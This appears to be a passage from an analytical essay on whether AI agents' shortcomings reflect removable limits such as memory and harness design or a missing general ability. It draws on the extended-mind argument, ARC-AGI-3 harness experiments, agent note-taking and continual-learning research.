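Firestone describes image-recognition programs that confidently labeled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The labels seemed bizarre, but the programs had to pick from a fixed list. When researchers made people choose from such labels too, people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

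Unequal preparation can also make a comparison unfair. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than LLMs on complicated sentences, but only the people had received instructions and training. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the LLMs did at least as well as the people. Researchers may also compare machines with an idealized person, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation".

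### Otto and his notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of whatever he needs to remember. Otto hears about an exhibition, looks up the museum's address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They hold that if we would call a process part of thinking when it happened inside the head, we should also call it part of thinking when it happens outside.

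If the ability is getting around the city, Otto passes all four tests. The notebook ends his failures without changing his brain, it works for any fact he can write down, and he still makes the decisions. We also consider other people capable when they rely on diaries and address books.

Otto's notebook qualifies because it meets three conditions. He always has it with him and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can find things in it easily, and he trusts what it says. Clark and Chalmers are less sure about a fourth condition, that he consciously accepted each entry at some point in the past.

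An agent's notes often fail the condition that the agent consult them, because the harness may not load them or the model may answer without looking. *The Library Theorem* (2026) argues that a model with an indexed file store is "a different cognitive system", not just a model with a tool, but only if it uses the store instead of relying on what it already knows. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) puts more weight on speed. It counts a store that the agent can read in about 100 microseconds as a candidate for the agent's own memory, and one that takes 110 milliseconds over a network as an external tool. Clark and Chalmers would probably disagree. They imagine another museum visitor, Lucy, whose biological memory has an unusually slow connection to the rest of her mind, and they say she still believes what she can retrieve from it.

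Popple (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Write Kind of Memory*, arguing that human memory reconstructs the past and helps regulate what we believe, while a notebook does neither. For example, Inga might suddenly realize that two things she heard months apart contradict each other. Otto would notice the same contradiction in his notebook only if he happened to read both entries. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a possible reply from later philosophers, who think a tool can be part of someone's thinking by complementing the brain, even if it works differently. That may save the claim that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, but it means giving up the claim that his memory is as good as Inga's. An agent with notes could likewise be a single thinking system and still remember worse than a person.

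### A whispering expert, a calculator and a game

Suppose a weak student takes an exam while an expert whispers the answers. The student passes the removal test, because the failures disappear while the student's brain stays the same. If the expert knows every subject, the student passes the breadth test as well. But we do not credit students with answers other people give them. The expert does all the thinking, and the student would write down even an absurd answer.

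Harding and Sharadin rule out a similar case, in which a model succeeds only by repeating an answer in the prompt. A user who corrects an agent at every step is in the expert's position. Together they may get a lot of useful work done, but this shows very little about whether the agent is general.

Clark and Chalmers allow one person to serve as another's memory. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names and relied on his wife, Nell, who almost always did. The student's case is different because Wooden still did the coaching himself, whereas the student contributed nothing that the exam was testing.

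Whether someone who uses a calculator has shown an ability depends on which ability is being tested. An engineer who uses one can still take credit for designing a bridge, but a child who uses one in an arithmetic test has not shown that they can do arithmetic. The philosopher Gertler reads Clark and Chalmers as saying that a calculator could even be part of someone's mind if they always carried and consistently used it.

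Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about LLMs that raised the same issue. LLMs did well on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" but worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled version also required counting letters, which LLMs did badly without a tool for running code. If the defenders are right, giving the model that tool is fair in a test of analogies, but not in a test of counting.

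A harness for one game can resemble either the calculator or the expert. ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on all the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying moves that people made. The model contributes nothing, so the score is no evidence about the model. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also reports on harnesses that researchers built with three of the games in mind. One of these raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The gain shows that the model could read the screen and play well once it had a suitable strategy. But the harness fails the breadth test because it helped with only one of the two games, and to the extent that it supplied the strategy, it also fails the division-of-labor test.

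A harness that the agent writes for itself is better evidence. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that started two Pokémon games with no memory, no handmade tools and no special software for the game. It reached the early and middle milestones about as efficiently as an agent with a handmade harness. The model worked out what help it needed, which is a large part of a human designer's work.

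### Why the tests disagree about memory

Good notes can save the invoice agent from having to rediscover the code every morning, so to that extent this case passes the removal test. It also does well on breadth, because the same note-taking system could serve almost any job. The result of the division-of-labor test depends on which ability is in question. For programming, the notes only store what the model worked out, but for remembering, they do what the model cannot.

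Showing that a person would struggle just as much under the same constraint also doesn't settle whether an agent lacks intelligence. A genius with amnesia would struggle as much as an agent without notes, but amnesia is itself the loss of a mental ability, unlike a locked filing cabinet or a blurry screen, which only limits access to information.

Requiring the weights to stay the same also biases the removal test against remedies that change them. The requirement makes sense for most abilities, since training might add the ability being tested for. But people's brains change whenever they learn something, and we still consider them the same people. If a model could update its own weights as it worked, the updates might simply be how it remembers. A fairer rule for memory would allow weight changes that came from the agent's own experience, as long as the same method worked in every job.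 A model that developers trained separately for each job would still fail the test.

Choosing a definition of AGI settles some of these conflicts. Notes can replace memory under OpenAI's definition but not under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. Under ARC Prize's definition, they can replace it only if the agent learns from them as fast as people learn from experience.

It also matters whether we assess the model or the agent. Harding and Sharadin suggest that whatever stays fixed in every evaluation of a model can count as part of it. If developers always supplied a model with the same memory system, we could reasonably start to treat the two as one. The combination might then be general even though the LLM alone was not.

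### Observations that would favor one view

The two views make different predictions about how well agents do once people use them, so adoption lag does not affect the comparison.

ARC Prize made one such prediction in April 2026, when it argued that reasoning models can automate work only in areas that their training covers well and where they can get exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. It said that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of a field in this way. This probably overstates the difference, since people also reason better about subjects they know, but the prediction is testable.

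The table gives the clearest version of each view. The truth could be in between. For example, agents might need only better notes for some jobs but lack an ability that other jobs require.

| Observation | If removable limitations are the problem | If an essential ability is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with an unchanged model, good notes and full access does one job for a month | It improves about as fast as a new employee, even on cases its notes do not cover | It improves while there are facts to write down, then levels off and repeats errors of judgment |
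| Developers give the same memory system to agents in many unrelated jobs | Most of the agents get much better | Few get much better until developers adapt the system to each job |
| Agents start work in a field with little training data and no exact way to check answers | With enough background information, they do nearly as well as in programming | They do much worse until developers train a model for that field |
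| Skilled people do the job with only the agent's tools, notes and view of the screen | They make many of the same mistakes | They soon do much better than the agent |
| A new model succeeds where an older one failed, and developers give the older one the same harness | The older model mostly catches up | The older model still fails |
| Developers let the model write the parts of the harness that people used to write | The agent does about as well as before | The agent does much worse |

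## What happens when the same model is given better memory

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and ARC Prize in effect ran a removal test for memory. They kept each model's weights fixed and varied how much of its own earlier work it could see while playing unfamiliar games. The models did far better when they could see more. But newer models also did far better than older ones without this help, so the results give some support to each view.

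### How the games work

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games that ARC Prize designed to be unlike existing ones. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions, not even on how to win. The games use no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". They rely only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist and can collide. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine rules the player has already discovered.

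As the paper *ARC-AGI-3* explains, ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them finished. The median successful attempt took about eight minutes. These people also provide the baseline for scoring. If a fairly typical person among those who finished a level took *h* actions and an AI took *a*, the AI's score for that level is

min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

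An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The limit of 1.15 keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from inflating the total. Later levels count for more, unfinished levels score zero, and a game's total score cannot exceed 100%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an AI can think for any length of time without lowering its score.

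Most people score far below 100%, because many never finish a game and the squaring penalizes slow players. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

OpenAI's experiment used the 25 public games, which anyone can play. ARC Prize's official scores come from testing companies' models on 55 other games, the semi-private set. ARC Prize keeps the last 55 games for its competition.

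### What the standard harness keeps and discards

ARC Prize's standard harness shows the model the current screen and a record of earlier screens, moves and replies. It provides no tools, so the model cannot run code or open a file of notes. The model can leave itself a note only by writing it in its reply, which the harness passes on to the next turn.

Today's models do much of their thinking in private reasoning, text they generate before replying that the user does not see. OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history holds only about 42 screens. People need about 50 actions to finish one level of a public game, and in a level that long, a model can lose the record of its first moves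 before it finishes.

Suppose a model notices that a certain key rotates a bucket and reasons that it should rotate the bucket before dipping it in paint. If it replies with only the name of the key, on the next turn it will see that it pressed the key but not what it was planning to do.

ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT and Gemini models, unlike others, returned only an action and did not "think out loud". The original prompt told them that their entire reply would carry over to the next turn, but not that they should use it for notes. ARC Prize changed the prompt to say this explicitly in June 2026. It did not retest the six models it had already tested, because that would have cost about $40,000.

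OpenAI changed two settings. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in the history so the model can build on it at the next move. The second, compaction, which Codex also uses, replaces older history with a summary instead of dropping it. ARC Prize now has a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which lets a model use its own developer's versions of such features. These features contain no information about the games, and they preserve what a model learns during a game without changing its weights.

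### OpenAI's experiment

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. Its researchers looked through Sol's attempts and saw that the model spent a long time on each move and made little progress. They concluded that it had to work out the game from the beginning every time.

With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol reasoned less before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. It also solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

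This is good evidence that the standard harness had hidden some of Sol's ability. The settings also do well on the division-of-labor test because they preserved Sol's conclusions without supplying any conclusions or strategy. Sol used fewer tokens, so it is unlikely to have done better simply by thinking more.

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, and it published only one score for the two settings together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The 38.3% score is also still slightly below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

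### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

In September, ARC Prize ran its own comparison with Astra on the semi-private games. It repeated the test at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
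| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The Provider Adapter raised the score at every effort level and lowered the cost. At maximum effort, the run cost about $17,300 instead of $26,100. With the Provider Adapter, Astra also used, on average, about half as many actions per level as the human baseline.

Reasoning effort made a large difference in the standard harness and hardly any in the Provider Adapter. As TNW noted, Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. One likely explanation is that much of the thinking in the standard harness went into rediscovering what Astra had already worked out. But the Provider Adapter scores were so close to 100% that extra thinking had little room to help, so harder games might show a bigger effect.

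Surprisingly, Astra did twice as well in the standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. The harness kept Astra's visible replies but discarded its private reasoning, so Astra may have done worse at low effort because it did some of its thinking privately instead of in the reply, and then lost it.

Retained reasoning probably isn't the whole explanation. In the bottom row, reasoning effort was set to none, so there should have been little private reasoning to retain, yet the score still rose by 61.5 points. Most of that gain probably came from compaction or some other difference in how the Provider Adapter handles the history.

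ARC Prize runs each test only once, so differences of a point or two between rows mean little. One doubt Live Science mentioned about Astra's scores is that an advance draft of OpenAI's announcement gave 98.6% and the published version gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's table has both figures, 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched from one genuine result to another, though picking the best of six runs still favours the model.

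### A better model or better memory?

The widely reported comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% mixes the effect of a better model with the effect of better memory, because the two models used different harnesses, as TNW noted in correcting its own coverage. Changing only the model or only the memory is more informative.

In the standard harness on the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. The harness still discarded the models' earlier reasoning, so the newer models must have performed better without it. The improvement from GPT-5.5 to Sol is less certain than the one from Sol to Astra because ARC Prize changed the prompt after testing GPT-5.5, and the new prompt encouraged the kind of note-taking that GPT models had neglected.

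Anthropic's models improved in a similar way. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% in early June, when ARC Prize announced the new prompt. Less than two months later, its successor, Opus 5, scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder reports that ARC Prize attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning, and that Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and wrote its own equations for reflections.

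A model can work around a poor memory by writing compact notes, as Astra did in a notation it invented. One note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying (nothing) and which way it was facing (west). ARC Prize had seen other models take similar notes, but Astra's were denser and more precise. A model that writes such notes loses much less when the harness deletes its private reasoning.

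The earlier models' mistakes suggest that they lacked more than memory. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records. The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but did not work out how this could help it win. In the game with the bucket, Opus 4.7 knew by its sixth action how to rotate and dip the bucket, but never combined the two actions to copy the target picture.

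Forgetting could explain some of that, but it is a poor explanation for another common mistake, taking an unfamiliar game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off bricks. A third kind of mistake came from remembering a wrong idea, which better memory would have preserved. Opus 4.7 won the first level of one game in 37 actions with a wrong idea of what clicking did, carried the idea into the second level and never recovered.

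It is sometimes hard to tell whether poor memory caused a failure. Opus 4.8 cleared three levels of a game, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, trying five conflicting theories and repeating the same clicks. It may have forgotten why it had dropped each theory, or it may have lacked a good way to choose between them.

In the other comparison, both models had better memory. Sol reached 38.3% and Astra at least 96.7%, so giving Sol, the older model, the same kind of harness as Astra closed only part of the gap between them.

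However, Sol's score is from the public games, while Astra's scores are from the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, which matches the scores of Sol and Opus 4.8 in the standard harness, but the foundation's testing policy describes them as harder. When ARC Prize checks outside submissions, it accepts a difference of up to 15 points between the two sets. Adding 15 points to Sol's score would still leave it more than 40 points behind Astra, so the difference in games is unlikely to explain the gap.

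Sol therefore had at least two problems. The harness kept it from using some of its ability, and it was worse than Astra at working out the games. Part of Astra's advantage may come from training on similar games, which would raise its scores in both harnesses. TNW reports that Astra and Sol both scored 61 on a broader index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. This makes it less likely that Astra improved as much at everything else as it did at the games.

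### Which conditions are fair?

OpenAI argues that a benchmark measures the harness and settings as well as the model. It thinks tests should include retained reasoning and compaction because people who use ChatGPT and Codex get both. The company says this was not the first time it had traced a surprisingly low score on a public benchmark to a generic harness that dropped the model's reasoning.

The human comparison supports OpenAI here. By the parity test, a model that loses its reasoning after every move has a handicap that the human testers did not have. A person with the same handicap would probably do badly too, at least until they learned to write everything down.

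ARC Prize replies that its standard harness gives a model all the information it needs to solve each game and lets the model decide what to preserve. It believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under these conditions. A person who knew that only their written notes would be kept would presumably start taking notes, and a general intelligence should do the same. It is reasonable to expect this of a model that knows only its notes will be kept, but less reasonable to expect it of the models ARC Prize tested before it made this explicit in the prompt.

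The foundation's other reason for using a plain harness is that people can put their own intelligence into a harness, as they did with one that helped Claude Opus 4.6 in one game but not in another. That is a good reason to reject software tailored to the games, but not to reject retained reasoning, which developers built for ordinary work.

People also disputed whether the standard harness treated companies equally. According to The Decoder, the question was whether ARC Prize had used an older kind of OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's already had. If so, part of the difference between companies' scores came from the interface. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and labels them.

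The paper anticipated that the line between model and harness would move. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which outside researchers first applied to a model and which was later built into OpenAI's o1. If compaction becomes a permanent part of how companies provide their models, it will make less sense to ask how well the models perform without it.

More recent scores suggest that the two harnesses measure somewhat different abilities. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with a provider adapter and 49.8% in the standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the standard harness, the highest result so far. ARC Prize's *Results* gives Fable's best score as 97.7%, presumably with an adapter. The two models are thus almost equal when software manages their memory, but Fable is much better when the model itself has to choose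 what to write down.

But that is only one ability, and a model could be poor at it and still reason well. The adapter scores may even be the better measure by Chollet's standard of learning efficiency, because they show how few moves a model needs when nothing interferes with what it has learned.

GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one. ARC Prize has warned that a full score would not prove AGI, and this applies to both results because the games have fixed rules and clear goals either way. A model could remember the course of a game very well and still be unable to do a job when nobody can say exactly what would count as success.

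### Code, Pokémon and other tasks

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. Astra wrote solvers, such as those for the maze with guards, and programs that read the screen, searched for good moves and kept notes. In longer runs, it built a small software library for a single game. ARC Prize reports no score for these runs and treats them as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers could not run code.

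Still, Astra wrote the programs itself, so most of the credit belongs to the model. PRO-LONG also removes a different obstacle than the Provider Adapter does, because a program can follow a patrol's route through dozens of moves without error, so the model doesn't have to track each step.

Memory and code tools did little for some earlier agents. In May 2026, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a popular agent, to play the public games with both. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* gives its score as 5.2%, barely above the 4.9% that Opus 4.8 scored on the same games soon afterwards in the standard harness. The two tests may have used different models, which limits the comparison, but it suggests that a model has to be good enough to benefit from its tools.

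With newer models, even a fairly plain harness can be enough to do well on ARC-AGI-3. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* attributes its result to the same minimal harness that its customers use for ordinary agents. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia let Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, clear every level. That is not a score of 100%, which would also require clearing the levels in few moves. Both results fit OpenAI's view that a low score in the standard harness can greatly understate a model's ability.

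Karten independently arrived at something close to retained reasoning when he adapted Continual Harness to these games. In Continual Harness, an agent builds its own tools and memory. His software used to rebuild the whole prompt after every step. It now does so only after a step that could change the state of the game, so the model keeps its chain of reasoning while it edits its notes or analyzes what it has seen.

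OpenAI suspected the standard harness partly because of results in other games. Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed, a role-playing game that takes people many hours, in a harness that gave it only the screen image. Claude Fable 5 had done the same with what Anthropic called a "minimal, vision-only harness". Neither model could finish all the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in the standard harness, although people finish most of them in minutes.

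These runs show that models can pursue a goal through a very long game when their software preserves enough of the history. They are weaker evidence of how models handle new situations. FireRed came out in 2004, and the models were surely trained on many guides to it, whereas ARC Prize designed its games so that no guide would help. The difference in results could therefore come from knowledge as much as from memory. OpenAI also mentions that Sol beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after Sol's training data ended. This is a better test of novelty, though a model that knows the first Slay the Spire would have an advantage.

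Outside games, the effect of the harness varies by task. It was large in Zhang and colleagues' coding results, where, as in games, an agent has to keep track of a long series of attempts. But the models in *CEO-Bench* lost money even in the short run, when they had far less to remember. Restoring an agent's memory helps most when the agent has already worked out something useful.

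## Whether learning on the job can be added to a finished model

With better memory, Astra kept what it had learned until the end of a game, whereas an employee remembers what they learn for years and keeps adding to it. Perhaps the most disputed question about agents is whether they can learn this way too, because some people regard continual learning as a feature that developers can add to a model, while others regard it as intelligence itself.

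*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents on professional work, defines continual learning broadly enough to include both taking notes and changing the weights. An agent has weights θ and also stores things outside them, such as notes, which make up its state *s*. After some experience *e*, an update rule *U* produces new versions of both:

(θ′, *s*′) = *U*(θ, *s*, *e*)

If developers freeze the weights, θ′ equals θ and everything the agent learns has to go into *s*.

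### Notes and documents

The simplest method is to keep notes. Short ones go into every later prompt, while longer documents stay on disk for the agent to search. This works best for facts, such as which folder holds the invoices or which language a customer prefers.

Suppose an agent has a context window of a million tokens and uses half of it for each task. When it finishes a task, it summarizes those 500,000 tokens in a note of 1,000. At ten tasks a day, the notes grow by 10,000 tokens a day and fill the other half of the window after 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which can take over the notes, shorten them and continue working. If most notes only give a document's location, the space lasts much longer.

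This takes little computation, but each note is 500 times shorter than the history it replaces, and the agent has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need. *KVMem* (2026) explains why some loss is unavoidable. If *C*(*H*) is the summary of a history *H*, two different histories can have the same summary, *C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂), and an agent that has only the summary cannot tell which of them happened. For example, the invoice agent might note that one test fails for reasons unrelated to dates. It could write the same note whether the test had always failed or had started failing after an update that morning. If a customer complains about the update a week later, the agent cannot tell from the note whether the test was already failing before the update.

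*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) measured such losses by giving Claude 2,000 facts about drugs and compressing them by a factor of about 37. Asked about 20 of the facts, the model answered 8 correctly and reported that the other 12 were gone. Random facts are hard to compress because nothing marks one as more important than another, but summaries can lose important details too. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) describes a medical agent whose summary drops the line about a patient's penicillin allergy. It also tested a common shortening method on the instructions of 50 real agents, and only half of the safety rules remained.

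Keeping the full record on disk avoids this loss, but an agent may find the right fact and still not use it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports that agents running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, failed to act on a correct fact in their prompt about half the time. Stronger models probably do better.

Some optimists expect larger context windows to make summaries unnecessary. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel presents their argument that an agent could keep six months of work in its window, about as long as a new employee may need to become productive. The agent in the example above uses 5 million tokens a day, or over 600 million in six months of working days, so its window would have to grow several hundredfold. Unlike a 1,000-token note, a window that large would give the agent every example to draw on, including those with lessons it had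 never put into words.

### Written skills

An agent can also write down procedures and revise them when they fail. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) had agents serve simulated customers of a bank whose rules were spread over about 700 documents. The agents tried each of 97 tasks four times. After each attempt, the agent wrote a rule for handling that situation and saved it in a collection it could search later.

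Without these rules, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 24.8% of its attempts. When it had the rules and received the correct list of actions after each failure, it succeeded in 39.7%. The success rate of Mistral Large, a weaker model, rose to 1.6 times its original level when the model received only success or failure as feedback, and to 2.6 times when it also received corrections.

The weights never changed, so these gains came from the rules. But the tasks were repeated, so a rule could come close to storing the answer, and Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system. When each model could also read the rules the other had written, Mistral's success rate rose by 22 percentage points and Sonnet's by 7, which suggests that agents can share procedures even if they run on different models.

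The method requires an extra model call after each task, and someone or something has to tell the agent whether it succeeded. It fails when the agent draws the wrong lesson. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent playing a game about combining ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, the agent's software added an instruction never to try a range of others, including one that would have worked.

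Agents that learn by updating written instructions can also forget. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's prompt. Accuracy on finance questions rose by almost 40% while GEPA was using them to improve the prompt, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after GEPA switched to biology. *Memory as Belief* (2026) compared several memory methods on five benchmarks and found that some did worse than having no memory. One likely reason is that they retrieved memories that looked relevant but didn't help.

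### Do agents improve with practice?

Li and colleagues designed 20 text games with hidden rules that players could not know in advance. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while hard work does not. Agents played each game five times, or ten if it was especially difficult, and repeated the whole series three times from scratch. Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game. A score of 100 is roughly the best possible result. "Improvement" compares the last two or three attempts with the first two or three.

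| Player | Highest score | Average score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Opus 5 with a plain record of earlier attempts | 60.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Opus 5 with no memory of earlier attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Best student at each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

Opus 5 improved only when it had access to its earlier attempts. Its weights were the same in all three rows, so this is a successful removal test. In Claude Code, where it could decide when to review its history or run a calculation, Opus 5 improved far more than the average student.

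The row for the best students overstates human performance, because Li and colleagues picked the highest scorer at each game afterwards. The comparison with the average student may favor the agents, since the students could not use code and some may not have tried very hard. The best players had a clear advantage in that they varied their strategies more. After a worse attempt, the top three students at a game set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents running on Opus 5.

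An agent could improve by memorizing moves without understanding why they work. To test for this, Li and colleagues compared games that stayed the same with versions in which the characters or layout changed but the rules did not. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 4.9 points per attempt when nothing changed and only 2.2 when the details did. Opus 5's gain fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. In a game about pleasing bosses, Opus 5 applied a rule learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences again. Both models used the same software, so how well an agent draws general lessons depends at least partly on the model.

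Memory doesn't always help this much. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) tested agents on 17 tasks from psychology and found an average gain of 7.5 percentage points. The best kind of memory varied by task and model.

*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to real work. Each of its 120 tasks has five assignments for someone in a particular role, and the later assignments draw on the earlier ones. In one task, an engineer reviews possible upgrades to a chip design, then diagnoses a bug, adapts the fixes, gets security approval and writes a notice for customers. Agents keep their notes and skills throughout. The best combination, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments when it had one chance to correct each failure. It finished all five assignments in 28 of 120 tasks.

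The marking is severe, so those scores may not mean poor learning. To pass an assignment, an agent must satisfy every item on a list of about 27, and one failure ends the task, so all the remaining assignments count as failed too. Opus 5 passed 66% of the second assignments it reached, 69% of the third, 85% of the fourth and 70% of the fifth. Its pass rate did not fall steadily as the work went on, though the tasks in which it reached the later assignments were probably easier. *Continual Learning Exam* does not measure how much the agent's experience helped, which would require comparing the agent with a copy whose memory is wiped before each task.

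### Why new training can erase old knowledge

Changing the weights could in principle preserve more than notes can, including judgment that nobody can put into words. But a model's knowledge is spread over billions of weights, and each weight contributes to many answers. Training teaches the model a new fact by adjusting the weights to make the right answer more likely. Nothing in that step protects the other answers, so it can also change weights that older knowledge depends on, and the model can suddenly lose that knowledge. Researchers noticed this in small networks in 1989, and it is called catastrophic forgetting.

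Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts language models with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of neurons, while the cortex changes slowly. Developers often limit forgetting by mixing old training examples with the new ones. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, a method called LoRA. Transformer compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which can adjust recipes but not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

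In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a small model 20 invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked questions that required using the facts, such as how to melt a piece of Zorvathine. After training that only repeated each fact, the model correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first 19 facts. After training on 24 varied examples per fact, it correctly answered 46%. The original model got 91% right, under more lenient marking, when the relevant fact was in the prompt.

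Whether the model could still use an old fact depended mostly on how it learned later ones. In a second experiment, it could still use an old fact 44% to 48% of the time if it had learned the next ten facts from varied examples, but only 8% to 9% if it had learned them by repetition. Even when the model failed every question about a fact, some knowledge of it typically remained, since the model still assigned the original statement a much higher probability than it had before training. Forgetting may therefore be partly a failure to access knowledge the model still has, which might be easier to fix than a complete loss.

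Skills may be easier to preserve than isolated facts. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a task *x* together with an expert's solution *c*, and the student sees only the task. The student writes an answer *y*, and training then reduces the difference between the probabilities that the two give to each next token:

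*D*(π_student(*y* | *x*) ‖ π_teacher(*y* | *x*, *c*))

Here *D* measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Because the student practices on its own answers, and the teacher is only the same model with a hint, the weights do not have to change much. In the experiment, one model learned three skills in turn and kept all of them. With ordinary training, it lost much of each skill when it started learning the next.

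Self-distillation depends on the model's ability to learn from the example in its prompt. On a test of software tool use, the model solved 42% of the tasks by itself and all of them when given a suitable solution in its prompt. Self-distillation can make that kind of improvement permanent, but it is less likely to help with tasks the model cannot do even after being shown how.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tried a version of this method on a different series of tasks. Of the eight methods tested, only this one left the model at or above its starting level on all three tasks. However, it was slow to replace outdated facts, probably because it keeps the model close to its earlier state. Reinforcement learning replaced them more readily but was sensitive to errors in the reward. Developers therefore have to balance retaining old knowledge against updating it. *Self-Distillation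 for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise describes the existing remedies for forgetting as trade-offs.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating weights is losing certification, since existing tests and sign-offs apply only to the old weights. Giving each customer different weights would also make the service less efficient, because companies now save money by using the same weights to answer many customers at once.

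### The overhang argument

An overhang is unused potential that a single advance could release. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a post from early 2026, argues that models already have two kinds of superhuman memory, the knowledge in their weights and the hundreds of pages in their context window, but that nothing moves from the window into the weights. If developers found a way to do this in large models, the models could build up skills from one task to the next, and AGI might arrive sooner than people expect.

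The post bases this mainly on two designs from Google. The first, Titans, adds a small memory network to a language model. When the model reads something surprising, the software stores it by slightly adjusting the memory network's weights, and older contents gradually fade. The main model stays frozen and consults the memory network when needed. In a test that scattered facts through a million-token text, a fine-tuned version answered more than 90% of the questions correctly.

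Its successor, Hope, has parts that change at different speeds. The fast ones can take in new information while the slow ones preserve what the model already knows. In one experiment, models had to use text in their prompts to learn Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with little written material. An ordinary model forgot much of the first language when it learned the second. A model with three levels of memory did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language.

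The researchers also took an existing model, Llama 3, replaced some of its frozen parts with ones that could keep changing, and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. The modified model was then better than several rival methods at learning new categories one after another. This is some evidence against Javed's view that developers would have to start from scratch, although modifying a model this way takes much more work than letting an agent keep notes.

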